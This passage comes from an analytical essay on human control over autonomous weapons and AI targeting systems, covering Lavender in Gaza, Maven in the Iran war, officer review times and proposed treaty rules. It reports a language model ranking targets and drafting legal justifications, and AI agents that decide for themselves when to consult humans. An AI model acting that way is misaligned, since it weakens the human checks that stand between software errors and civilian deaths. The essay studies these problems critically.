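- *Area and time*: the commander decides where the weapon may search, when it starts and when it switches itself off.
- *Target profile*: he decides what the weapon must detect before it strikes. He might require radar, sound and ground vibration all to indicate a tank, or load a list of markings that it must never attack.

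These limits can make up for one another. If a weapon can't tell tanks from farm machinery, the commander can keep it away from farmland or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. On soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration, he may have to switch off the vibration sensor and rely more on the other sensors. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be only in the policy loop.

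Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that take over his judgement. If a soldier decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in a particular grid square and sends a weapon that does so, the weapon is *will-extending* because it carries out his decision. A *will-offloading* system leads its user to stop judging for himself. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to people who then defer to it. On this view, Tank-search may involve more human control than Approval, even though nobody can stop the munition in Tank-search and two people could stop the bomb in Approval.

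This seems right about the comparison, but Wood makes control too easy to have. He objects to the tracking condition because, he says, we control many things that don't respond to our moral reasons. A man controls his thermostat, for example, even though it doesn't respond to the fact that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room. Similarly, Wood says, someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun and is using it with criminal negligence. But this person controls whether the gun fires, not who gets hurt, and people who demand meaningful control over weapons presumably care about who gets hurt. As Wood would reply, nobody fully controls outcomes, but a careful marksman controls them much better than the man firing into the air, and an account of *meaningful* control ought to distinguish the two.

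Wood excludes weapons that keep learning during use, because a commander who approves a target profile hasn't approved the changes the weapon later makes to it. Yet the "smart" version of his thermostat may also learn this way, and he says that it remains under its owner's control. He allows software that engineers trained beforehand and that no longer changes, even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

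He also assumes that everyone involved is acting in good faith and trying to obey the law, because he thinks that if they aren't, no rule will matter and there is no point in discussing control. But most rules are for people somewhere between good faith and bad. A commander may sincerely want to spare civilians and still extend a search by three hours because the first hour found nothing and his superiors want results. Nobody outside his own army is likely to notice. If the limits are all that protects the civilians, we need to know who can loosen them.

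### From two days to one hour

A hypothetical example shows how much difference limits can make. A commander wants to send an anti-tank munition into an area with 60 square kilometres of farmland and 40 of woodland. The munition can't tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large harvester. On average, one of these civilian machines comes into view per hour in every 100 square kilometres of farmland, and one per hour in every 1,000 square kilometres of woodland.

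He calculates the expected number of machines by multiplying each rate by the area and the time, then adding the results. For two days this gives 48 × (0.6 + 0.04), or about 31. If the machines appear independently and he expects *m* of them, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − *e*^(−*m*).

| Search | Civilian machines expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for two days | 31 | Almost certain |
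| 100 km² for one hour | 0.64 | 47% |
| 10 km² with the same mix of land, for one hour | 0.064 | 6% |
| Only the 4 km² of woodland in that smaller area, for one hour | 0.004 | 0.4% |

In the top row of the table, the commander can foresee only that there will be many opportunities for error. The munition strikes once, so it can't destroy 31 machines, but if no tank turns up it will almost certainly destroy one of them. In the bottom row, he can say that the munition will probably meet no civilian machine, and he could send a drone to check the four square kilometres of woodland just before launch.

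The limits work in different ways, however. In a shorter search of a smaller area, the munition encounters fewer harvesters, but also fewer tanks if the tanks are spread evenly, so anything it strikes is just as likely to be a harvester as before. Leaving out the farmland improves the odds of striking a tank rather than a harvester about sixfold, provided that tanks are as common in the woods as in the fields. A commander who shrinks the area without knowing where the tanks are mostly makes the munition less likely to hit anything.

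When the attacker knows where the targets are, a shorter search also makes it more likely that he attacks those targets and not others that arrive later. Suppose a patrol has just seen tanks in a wood, and half of all such units move on within six hours. The chance that these tanks are still there is 89% after one hour but 0.4% after two days, so anything attacked at the end of a two-day search would probably have arrived after the sighting.

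The same limits help less with Person-search. Limiting the search to one hour leaves less time for fighters to go home or be wounded, and limiting it to one street exposes fewer people. But the commander cannot exclude civilians from the search area as he could exclude farmland, because the civilians whom the weapon might mistake for fighters live on that street. He could foresee the weapon's targets quite well if he confined it to a trench that only enemy soldiers enter, but he could not then use it to search a town.

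### What can change after launch

Using the averages in the table also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* discusses a newer version of the Harpy that can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars. In that time, civilians may arrive, or the enemy may move a mobile radar from an empty field to a place beside a school. A commander's judgment about the area that was correct at launch may be badly wrong by the time of the strike.

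They connect this with Himmelreich's account, on which a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from his order in all relevantly similar situations and would not happen without the order. To know he has this control, he must be confident that the battlefield still resembles his picture of it. That confidence fades with time, and faster when the enemy is trying to surprise him.

Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, so precautions have to increase with the delay. Wood is right that there is no sharp line, but if the delay is long enough, the commander runs out of precautions to take. A commander can check that a road is empty a minute before a shell lands on it, but not who will use it in the next nine hours, because those people may not have decided yet.

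Roff and Moyes suggest a better way to set the time limit. They say a person must start using a weapon while the information he is acting on is still relevant. If we apply this to the whole search and not just the launch, the search should end before the facts that justified it are likely to have changed. An hour may be too long beside a busy road, while a day may be short enough in a remote area of sea. A two-day search of an inhabited town would almost always be too long.

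### Profiles of people, and mines

Wood's detailed examples are nearly all about vehicles, which matters more than he acknowledges. Adding a sensor gives a weapon more evidence about whether it has found a tank or a car, but may not help it tell a fighter from a civilian, since they weigh the same and are equally warm.

A commander who wants to destroy every tank in a grid square can write a profile that comes close to what he wants. If he wants to kill every enemy fighter in a town, the nearest he can get may be a profile of adults carrying long metal objects. The weapon would then correctly apply a profile that differs from what he wanted. By Wood's own standard, it is doubtful that such a weapon extends the commander's will.

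Wood points out that if people had to exercise control at the moment of attack, laying anti-tank mines would be inherently wrong, which he thinks it clearly isn't. Someone who lays a mine decides exactly where it will explode, so no autonomous weapon could have a tighter limit on area. But an ordinary mine has no limit on time, and may explode years after the war that justified laying it.

An anti-tank mine typically explodes only under something about as heavy as a vehicle. This crude target profile spares most people on foot, but not a farmer on a tractor or passengers on a bus. An anti-personnel mine explodes under a footstep, whether a soldier's or a child's. Most states have joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-tank mines.

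The comparison supports Wood up to a point. An anti-tank mine that disarms itself after a day, on a road that civilians can't reach, is similar to the munition in Tank-search, and arguably easier to control because it stays where the soldier put it. But a soldier who lays an anti-personnel mine can choose the exact spot, understand the mechanism perfectly and still have no idea whom it will kill. He could reduce the danger to civilians by fencing off the ground and setting a timer, but the mine's target profile would still give them no protection.

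### How much counts as one attack

Article 36 demands control over each individual attack, but the effect of this demand depends on what counts as an attack. If every strike is a separate attack, the demand rules out a gun that shoots down twenty missiles in a minute. Wood notes that in law "attack" can also mean a larger, concerted effort that includes many strikes. On that reading, a general could meet the demand by approving a week-long offensive, even if a thousand autonomous weapons then chose their own targets.

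Human Rights Watch, which supports a ban, tries to prevent this by insisting on control over individual attacks and "not simply overall operations". The intention is clearly right, but the wording doesn't specify where an attack ends and an operation begins.

We could count several strikes as one attack only if one person, on the information he has, can judge for all of them that the targets are lawful and the expected harm is not excessive. Twenty missiles fired at a ship easily meet this test, as do strikes on a column of tanks on an empty road. Strikes on the fighters in Person-search don't, because one fighter may be at a checkpoint, another in hospital and a third at his daughter's wedding, and each strike needs a separate judgement. The legal rule against treating separate targets in a town as one supports this test, since spreading the strikes over two days seems no better than spreading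 them over several streets.

### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to catch a weapon's mistakes, be answerable for what it does, and make the moral decisions about life and death. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it is used, and how it works, so they think no single standard fits every weapon. They rank control in five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

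| What happens | When they would allow it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default | Gunner, Artillery |
| Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | By default | None of the five cases |
| Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception, for example against targets chosen in earlier planning | Approval |
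| Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it | By agreed exception, for defence against objects such as missiles | Missile-defence guns |
| Software selects and attacks with nobody involved after activation | Only within extremely tight limits of time and space | Tank-search, Person-search |

The top two levels apply unless states have agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. This default is a good answer to Wood's assumption of good faith, because a commander under pressure can't decide for himself that his case is an exception.

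Amoroso and Tamburrini use the British Brimstone missile to show how tight the limits would have to be at the lowest level. If an operator fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, he has selected the targets. In another mode, the missile searches a box he has drawn on a map and attacks whatever matching target it finds there. They call this a borderline case but decide against it, because the missile seems to select the target instead of the operator. They add that an early version had only this mode, which was incompatible with Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

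That history shows only that the British didn't trust the missile to search for targets in a war fought among civilians, not that using it against an armoured column in empty country would have been wrong. Tank-search does even worse than Brimstone by Amoroso and Tamburrini's standard, because its munition can circle for an hour. But if the commander has good reason to believe that every tank in the area is hostile, it is hard to say what is lost when he doesn't choose a particular one, apart from the chance that he would have spared it.

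Like the labels for the loop, the levels rank people by what they do rather than what they know. A crew shelling old coordinates therefore ranks above a commander who has watched a wood all morning before launching a munition into it. Amoroso and Tamburrini do say that operators need proper training and information they can understand, but a commander could have both and still know very little about the place he is attacking.

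### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes dropping the word "control". Many Western armies practise *mission command*, in which a commander explains what he wants to achieve, sets limits, and lets subordinates decide how to do it. The proposal extends this to machines. A machine given its commander's intent and limits can carry on alone if the enemy jams its radio link.

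Kate Devitt, who introduced the term in 2023, meant a more cautious version. She modelled it on the directives in which patients state in advance which treatments they would accept. People would similarly decide beforehand which actions a machine may take in which situations, an approach close to Wood's view.

The newer proposal gives machines more freedom. In its main example, a driverless vehicle is taking a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when he finds out, and the soldier reaches the surgeons alive. The proposal treats this as the sort of initiative a good human subordinate would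 show.

Exceeding the vehicle's limit was probably right for the soldier, since the limit was meant to protect him as the patient. But the example involves no attack and would be a bad model for one. If a munition followed a tank two kilometres outside its search area, the extra risk would fall on people the commander had never considered. He had judged the attack permissible only within the area he had checked.

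Mission command also relies on trust between people who have trained together and share an understanding of what they are doing. *Meaningful Human Command* concedes that mutual trust doesn't apply to machines, and that a commander can at most have confidence in how a machine will behave. He can have that confidence in a munition only if its limits still hold when it loses radio contact. If it loses contact at the edge of its assigned area with a tank just outside, it should break off the attack, even if a good sergeant would have gone on.

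## Human approval of targets proposed by software

A commander who launches a munition he can't recall must at least decide what it may attack, where and for how long. When software proposes targets, it picks out a person and an officer only has to agree. The officer and the pilot can each refuse, so there is a human in the loop, and armies that use targeting software point to the officer when critics object.

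Human approval of targets proposed by software protects people only if the person approving them would probably refuse a bad target. If he approves every target he sees, the same people die as would without him. If he rejects one target in ten at random, he changes the outcome but spares fighters and civilians alike.

### What an officer needs in order to judge

To find a mistake, an officer needs time, independent information and competence. A few seconds may be enough to check a tank on a desert road, while checking a man in a block of flats could take hours. The information has to include something besides the software's own conclusion, such as the original video or an intercepted call. If the screen shows only a name and a score, more time doesn't help. The officer also has to know enough to use the evidence, including how the software tends to go wrong.

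An officer who approves targets must be able to act on the mistakes he finds, so he needs the authority to refuse a target without being penalized. Informal penalties matter as well as courts martial. If officers who approve forty targets a day get praise and officers who approve ten get angry phone calls, most will learn to approve forty.

Having more of one of these five things doesn't make up for lacking another. An officer with plenty of time, a full file and ten years' experience adds nothing if his orders are to accept whatever the software proposes. Having all five makes judgement possible but doesn't guarantee that it is good, since an officer who has them may still approve a strike out of hatred.

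Officers approved targets in a hurry long before targeting software existed, usually relying on an intelligence analyst's assessment. But the analyst had looked at the evidence, so somebody had judged the target even if the officer hadn't. When software does the analyst's work, the officer's approval may be the only judgement a human makes about the person targeted.

### Lavender and the Gospel

After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used two systems to help find targets in Gaza. Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other objects as targets, and Lavender proposes people. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

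On their account, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data on known members which features to look for. A book by the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 describes a similar machine and gives examples of such features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. The number depended on where officers set the threshold, and one officer said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets.

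The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and found that the software had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior militants, they checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. An officer called B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

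The staff sampled people already on the list, so the 10% would be the share of the list that was wrong, and it already accounts for the low base rate of fighters in Gaza. On a list of 37,000, that is about 3,700 people. The true share may have been higher. A sample taken at one threshold is poor evidence about the longer list that a lower threshold produces. The magazine also describes the check as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers.

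Checking the target's sex would have caught few of these mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 marked people are on the list by mistake and 20 of those are women, the check removes only the 20 women, so 80 of the remaining 980 people, or about 8%, are still there by mistake. Checking for a male voice couldn't catch the error B. said was most common, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

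B.'s figures also suggest that he wasn't short of time, since 60 targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He presumably had other duties, but the army seems not to have asked him to look at anything that would have taken longer. Another officer defended this, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower and that the army had to accept the margin of error. Officers also said that they had to treat Lavender's choices much like orders and that superiors shouted at them for more targets. If all this is accurate, B. lacked independent information and real authority to refuse, and would have faced consequences for refusing.

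People also made important choices at other stages. According to the officers, the army decided in advance that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and one officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in the rules humans had set, not in malfunctioning machines. That may be right, but it doesn't justify the approvals, because an officer who checks only for a male voice can't correct a bad rule or a malfunctioning machine.

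### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this account. In a statement first published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a human analyst always identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It says analysts must examine the software's suggestions independently, and commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike instead of by category. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

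The IDF's account and the officers' account overlap, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls them "at least partially consonant". Both describe software that sorts intelligence and a human who approves targets. Some of their apparent disagreements may arise because the IDF mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did, and officers can skip a careful examination that the rules require. But the accounts do contradict each other on whether the software rated people by how likely they were to be militants, and on whether a fixed number of civilian deaths was allowed in strikes on junior militants.

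We can't settle these questions from outside. Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify the unnamed officers' claims. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, made the same point about nine months into the war, though it said the evidence suggested that the tools served speed more than accuracy. The officers also disagree with each other. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, about when others said the army first allowed them to rely on Lavender's lists.

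Human Rights Watch (2024) later found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports concerns about the software but doesn't confirm that officers took 20 seconds to approve a target. It remains unproven how long they typically took and how many people died because Lavender had wrongly marked them.

### American targeting in Iran

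In the war with Iran, American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, which classifies possible targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Military Times also reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranks the targets by importance within Maven and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The justification gives an officer who reads it no independent information, because it comes from the system he is supposed to be checking.

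American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) cites the Trump administration's total of 11,000 targets by the war's 32nd day, while O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 13,000 after a month.

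Much less is known about how people approved these targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, Newsmax reports. After the strike on the school in Minab, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. Bloomberg's report remained unconfirmed in late October because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

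David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that doesn't answer the lawmakers, because a person can make the final decision about a target without verifying it.

A similar gap appeared in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had demanded that nobody use its model, Claude, for fully automated strikes or for tracking American citizens. The demand about automated strikes would rule out using Claude for Person-search but, as worded, would not rule out using it for Approval, however little the officer did.

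### The arithmetic of attention

Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Dividing the officers' time by the number of targets shows roughly how fast they would have to work to keep up.

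Suppose 20 officers each spend ten hours a day checking targets and do nothing else. Together they have 12,000 minutes.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each target | Minutes per officer if two check each target separately | Officers needed to give each target two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 500 | 24 | 12 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 6 | 200 |

The actual number of officers isn't public. *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, from the Bulgarian outlet Money.bg, relays American press reports that about 20 people now do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks, but that figure isn't a count of the people who check targets. Israel's pace in Gaza was similar to the pace of the American strikes in the lower rows of the table. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that Israeli forces had struck more than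 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, which works out to over 300 a day.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If everyone worked 40-hour weeks, the time per target fell from at least 50 hours to less than two and a half minutes. Even if the one person worked 16 hours a day without a day off, each target got under seven minutes. Palantir sells the system, and other people may have checked the targets afterwards. But if Sankar's figures are even roughly right, most of the human attention that targets used to receive during planning is gone.

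The table may understate the officers' work, because they also have to examine proposals that they reject. On the other hand, many targets need little attention. If an army has studied an airfield for years, twelve minutes is plenty to confirm that it is still an airfield. Twelve minutes might even have been enough to notice the football field at the Minab school, if an officer had opened a recent satellite image.

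An army also partly chooses how much time its officers have to review targets. The highest figure in the table is 200 officers, which is not many for an army that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. If it can't find that many officers, it can strike fewer targets. It can't always wait when missiles are on their way, but a long-standing building will usually still be there a few hours later.

### An experiment with a random adviser

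Officers with enough time may still defer to the software. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine's advice in a simulated drone war.

Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, then gave them twelve rounds of a targeting task. In each round, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, but they didn't know its answers were random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

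| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than one projected on a screen. Online, people deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its answers as text in 65.1%.

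Changing one's mind in this situation can be reasonable. The participants were unsure of their first answers, and someone who half-remembers a symbol should listen to a witness who saw it better. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was such a witness. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and they never learned whether its answers were right. Yet the online participants rated its ability at the task well above their own, at 3.78 out of 5 compared with 2.85.

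The percentages probably don't carry over to trained staff. The participants came from a university and the internet, and were remembering symbols, not studying intelligence. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not set out to model real military targeting. Real software also performs better than chance, and trained officers have procedures and colleagues to help them. They may also learn from past mistakes, if someone tells them about those mistakes.

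In one respect, though, the experiment made independent judgement easier than Approval does, because participants had to commit to an answer before they heard the robot's. The officer in Approval sees the software's answer first and may never consider another.

An officer who approves targets proposed by software may have good reason to defer to it. Suppose he knows that the software is right 90% of the time, while he would be right 80% of the time on the same evidence. If he can't tell which of its answers are doubtful, he will make the fewest mistakes by always agreeing with it, but then his approval won't prevent any of its mistakes. As software improves, officers will have more reason to defer to it, so a human check will be worth having only if the human has information that the software lacks.

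### Three limits on human control

Elke Schwarz, Renic's co-author on the reply to Heller, doubts that people can keep meaningful control over such systems at all. In an essay on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, she describes three limits on that control. She writes mainly about autonomous weapons but says the first limit also applies when a person reviews the machine's decisions.

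The first is cognitive. Drawing on Noel Sharkey, she distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning from the quick, automatic kind we use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. They tend to reason this way when they work with computers, especially fast ones. By the fortieth target of the day, approval is a routine task, however serious the consequences for the person targeted. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might overcome this, but she fears that operators can't understand an AI system well enough to notice when it is failing.

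Her second limit is that software can use only information that somebody has turned into data, and that it handles fixed categories such as chairs and cats much better than shifting ones such as friendship and enmity. One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described the same difficulty when he asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. The software gives such a person a number, and an officer who sees only the number can't tell that the person's status was uncertain.

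The third limit is time. Armies buy these systems for their speed, and that speed leaves people less time to intervene. Schwarz adds that software designed to recommend actions itself creates a sense of urgency.

These limits are real, but some are easier to change than others. A human analyst also works from incomplete data and vague categories, although he can say that a case is unclear. Urgency is unavoidable when a warship is under attack, but an army that bombs a junior militant at home at night has usually chosen when to strike. Schwarz's essay gives good reasons to expect poor judgement from officers who approve many targets quickly, but it doesn't show that an officer with a single file and a whole morning to review it can't judge it properly.

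### Which human, doing what

"A human in the loop" could refer to many jobs. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can exercise control over military AI in various ways, and that policies need a careful classification of them. With Lavender, for example, the officers said that people chose the training examples, set the threshold, fixed the number of civilian deaths the army would accept, and listened for a male voice. Any one of these jobs would satisfy a rule that required only human involvement.

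The officer who approves a target is the human in the loop, but he probably has less influence on who dies than the people whose decisions came earlier. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at human agency across a system's whole life. If engineers include civil defence workers among their examples of militants, an officer can't correct that error in a 20-second review. He can still catch some of the resulting mistakes if he sees the evidence, so careful design supplements his judgement rather than replacing it.

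Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that *AI agents* built on language models will worsen the position of the person who approves targets. These agents take a goal in ordinary words, plan the steps, use other tools and keep going until they judge the goal achieved. A commander might say that he thinks a hostage is in one of several trucks and ask which. The agent could search all the available video, find a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes, and name a truck.

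Older software asks for human input at points its designers fixed. An agent can decide when to ask, and may instead send another drone to look. It also interprets what it finds. For example, if a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted fuel request covers more than four trucks, the agent has to decide what the discrepancy means. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as events unfold. Because it remembers earlier events, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the officer.

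Davidovic sets a modest minimum for human involvement. Human judgement should be among the main things we mention when we explain and justify why a force struck one target and not another. But collecting and interpreting intelligence largely determines which target a force strikes. If AI agents do that work, she argues, human judgement is no longer part of the explanation, so armies can't justifiably use AI agents for this work in lethal operations under present and foreseeable conditions.

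She considers the objection that people judge the system when they design and test it, but replies that those judgements are too remote to explain a particular death once an agent has reinterpreted its goal and updated its memory. She also rejects the suggestion that people could supervise the agent as it works, because it does so much so quickly that they would need another AI system to supervise it.

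Her argument is strongest when the officer sees only the agent's summary, and weaker when he can open the file. He can't retrace everything the agent did, but he doesn't need to if he can watch the video of this truck and read the original intercept. If he then approves because of what he saw, his judgement is part of why the strike happens. He still relies on the agent's selection of evidence. A commander relies on human analysts in the same way, but they can have doubts about killing someone and say so.

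It is unclear how far armies have gone in this direction. Davidovic says there is no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by the American company Anduril, is built around a language model. But she quotes an American defence strategy of January 2026 that promises AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### Software that helps people check

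Software can also help officers find mistakes. The IDF says its tools help analysts make fewer errors by giving them easier access to relevant information. In a Washington Post report reprinted by the NZ Herald, it claimed that the tools had reduced harm to civilians. B. preferred the software because he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

There is little field evidence that targeting software protects civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. He found that civilian harm increased after the technology was introduced, and he found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This doesn't show that the software caused the increase.

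Software could still help officers judge targets. A program could compare each entry in a target database with the latest satellite image and flag any building that has changed. It could search as hard for evidence against a target as for evidence in favour, or hide its recommendation until the officer had recorded his own. But the ignored warnings before the Minab strike suggest that better warnings are of little use to officers whose superiors want speed.

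An army could also measure what its officers contribute. It could mix proposals it knows are wrong with the real ones, with safeguards so that nobody acts on the false ones, and count how many the officers reject. Suppose 100 of 1,000 real proposals are mistakes. Officers who catch 80% of the planted mistakes would probably miss about 20 of the real ones, while officers who catch 5% would miss about 95. If an army reports only that a human approved every target, nobody can tell from the report how many mistakes its officers catch.

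### Is Approval worse than Tank-search?

In Tank-search, the commander may have spent all morning judging whether it is permissible to attack the tank crews in his search area, whereas the officer in Approval has a label and a few seconds to decide. If he accepts the label without looking at any evidence, nobody has judged that this person may be killed, or made a careful judgement about a narrow group the person belongs to. In that case, Approval involves less human agency than Tank-search. It will probably also lead to more wrongful deaths, because fighters are harder to recognise than tanks and often live among civilians.

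Some of this difference comes from the targets, not the approval. To see what approval itself adds, we can add it to Tank-search. Suppose the munition sends back a picture before it strikes, and an officer has five seconds to say yes or no. Sometimes he will notice that the supposed tank is a bulldozer, so if everything else stays the same, this hurried check is better than none.

But a commander who expects the officer to catch mistakes may set looser limits. In the earlier example of farmland and woodland, an hour's search of ten square kilometres had a 6% chance of meeting a civilian machine, against 0.4% for a search of the woodland alone. If the commander includes the farmland because an officer is watching, and the officer catches half the mistakes, a risk of up to about 3% remains, more than seven times the risk of the narrower search with nobody watching. The officer would also be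 the obvious person to blame if the munition struck a harvester. Alexander (2025) argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that people who work closely with such machines may feel morally responsible for what the machines do, so the officer might well blame himself.

Approval has one advantage over Tank-search because someone can still change his mind about a particular person. An officer who has the video, an hour to watch it and no reason to fear refusing could notice that a man marked as a fighter is carrying a stretcher. He could also spare a fighter whom he was entitled to kill. Under these conditions, Approval is morally better than Tank-search against the same target. But when the officer has only a label and a few seconds, the Tank-search commander who studied the wood before launching his munition has taken more care over the people he may kill.

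## The limits that states and the Red Cross have proposed

An officer who approves a name in a few seconds satisfies any rule that requires only a human decision, so how governments word their rules matters a lot. Diplomats have argued about that wording for more than a decade, mostly without mentioning a moral theory. We can often tell which moral argument a position relies on by asking whether the position would still make sense if the weapons never struck the wrong target. If it wouldn't, the position is about results rather than who decides.

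### The Red Cross position

In 2021, the ICRC called for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. The treaty would limit what other autonomous weapons can attack, how long and how widely they can search, and how many strikes they can make. It would also keep them away from civilians and require that someone can supervise them and switch them off in time.

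The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people that would cover any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or any weapon whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase also appears in the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

The paper's main reason is that the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also fears that the weapons would spread to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

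These reasons concern the results of using autonomous weapons. A weapon that reliably spared the wounded would remove the first reason, but not the worry about who else might get hold of it. But ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line". If they meant that such targeting would be wrong even with a perfect weapon, they need an argument based on respect or dignity.

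The proposed ban doesn't fit very well with the argument that it is degrading for a machine to choose a man for death, because it would still let a machine select a tank and kill the crew inside. It is hard to see why being inside a tank would make this less degrading for the crew. The ban makes more sense as a precaution against mistakes, since tanks are much easier to recognise than fighters.

For the same reason, the ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military *by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Other objects become military only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text contained this restriction, but it was gone by July 2026, and the ICRC asked states to put it back.

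A ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would sometimes lead to more deaths. In Wood's example of the command centre, it would rule out the small drone, because the drone's target profile represents people, and leave the attacker with the bomb. The ICRC could reply that a pilot might fly the drone instead, and that commanders who are allowed to make exceptions will make too many. That is a reasonable defence of a general rule, but it doesn't show that every attack the rule forbids is wrong.

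### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, as *Warfare* notes. The updated version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the attack or prompt an operator for instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

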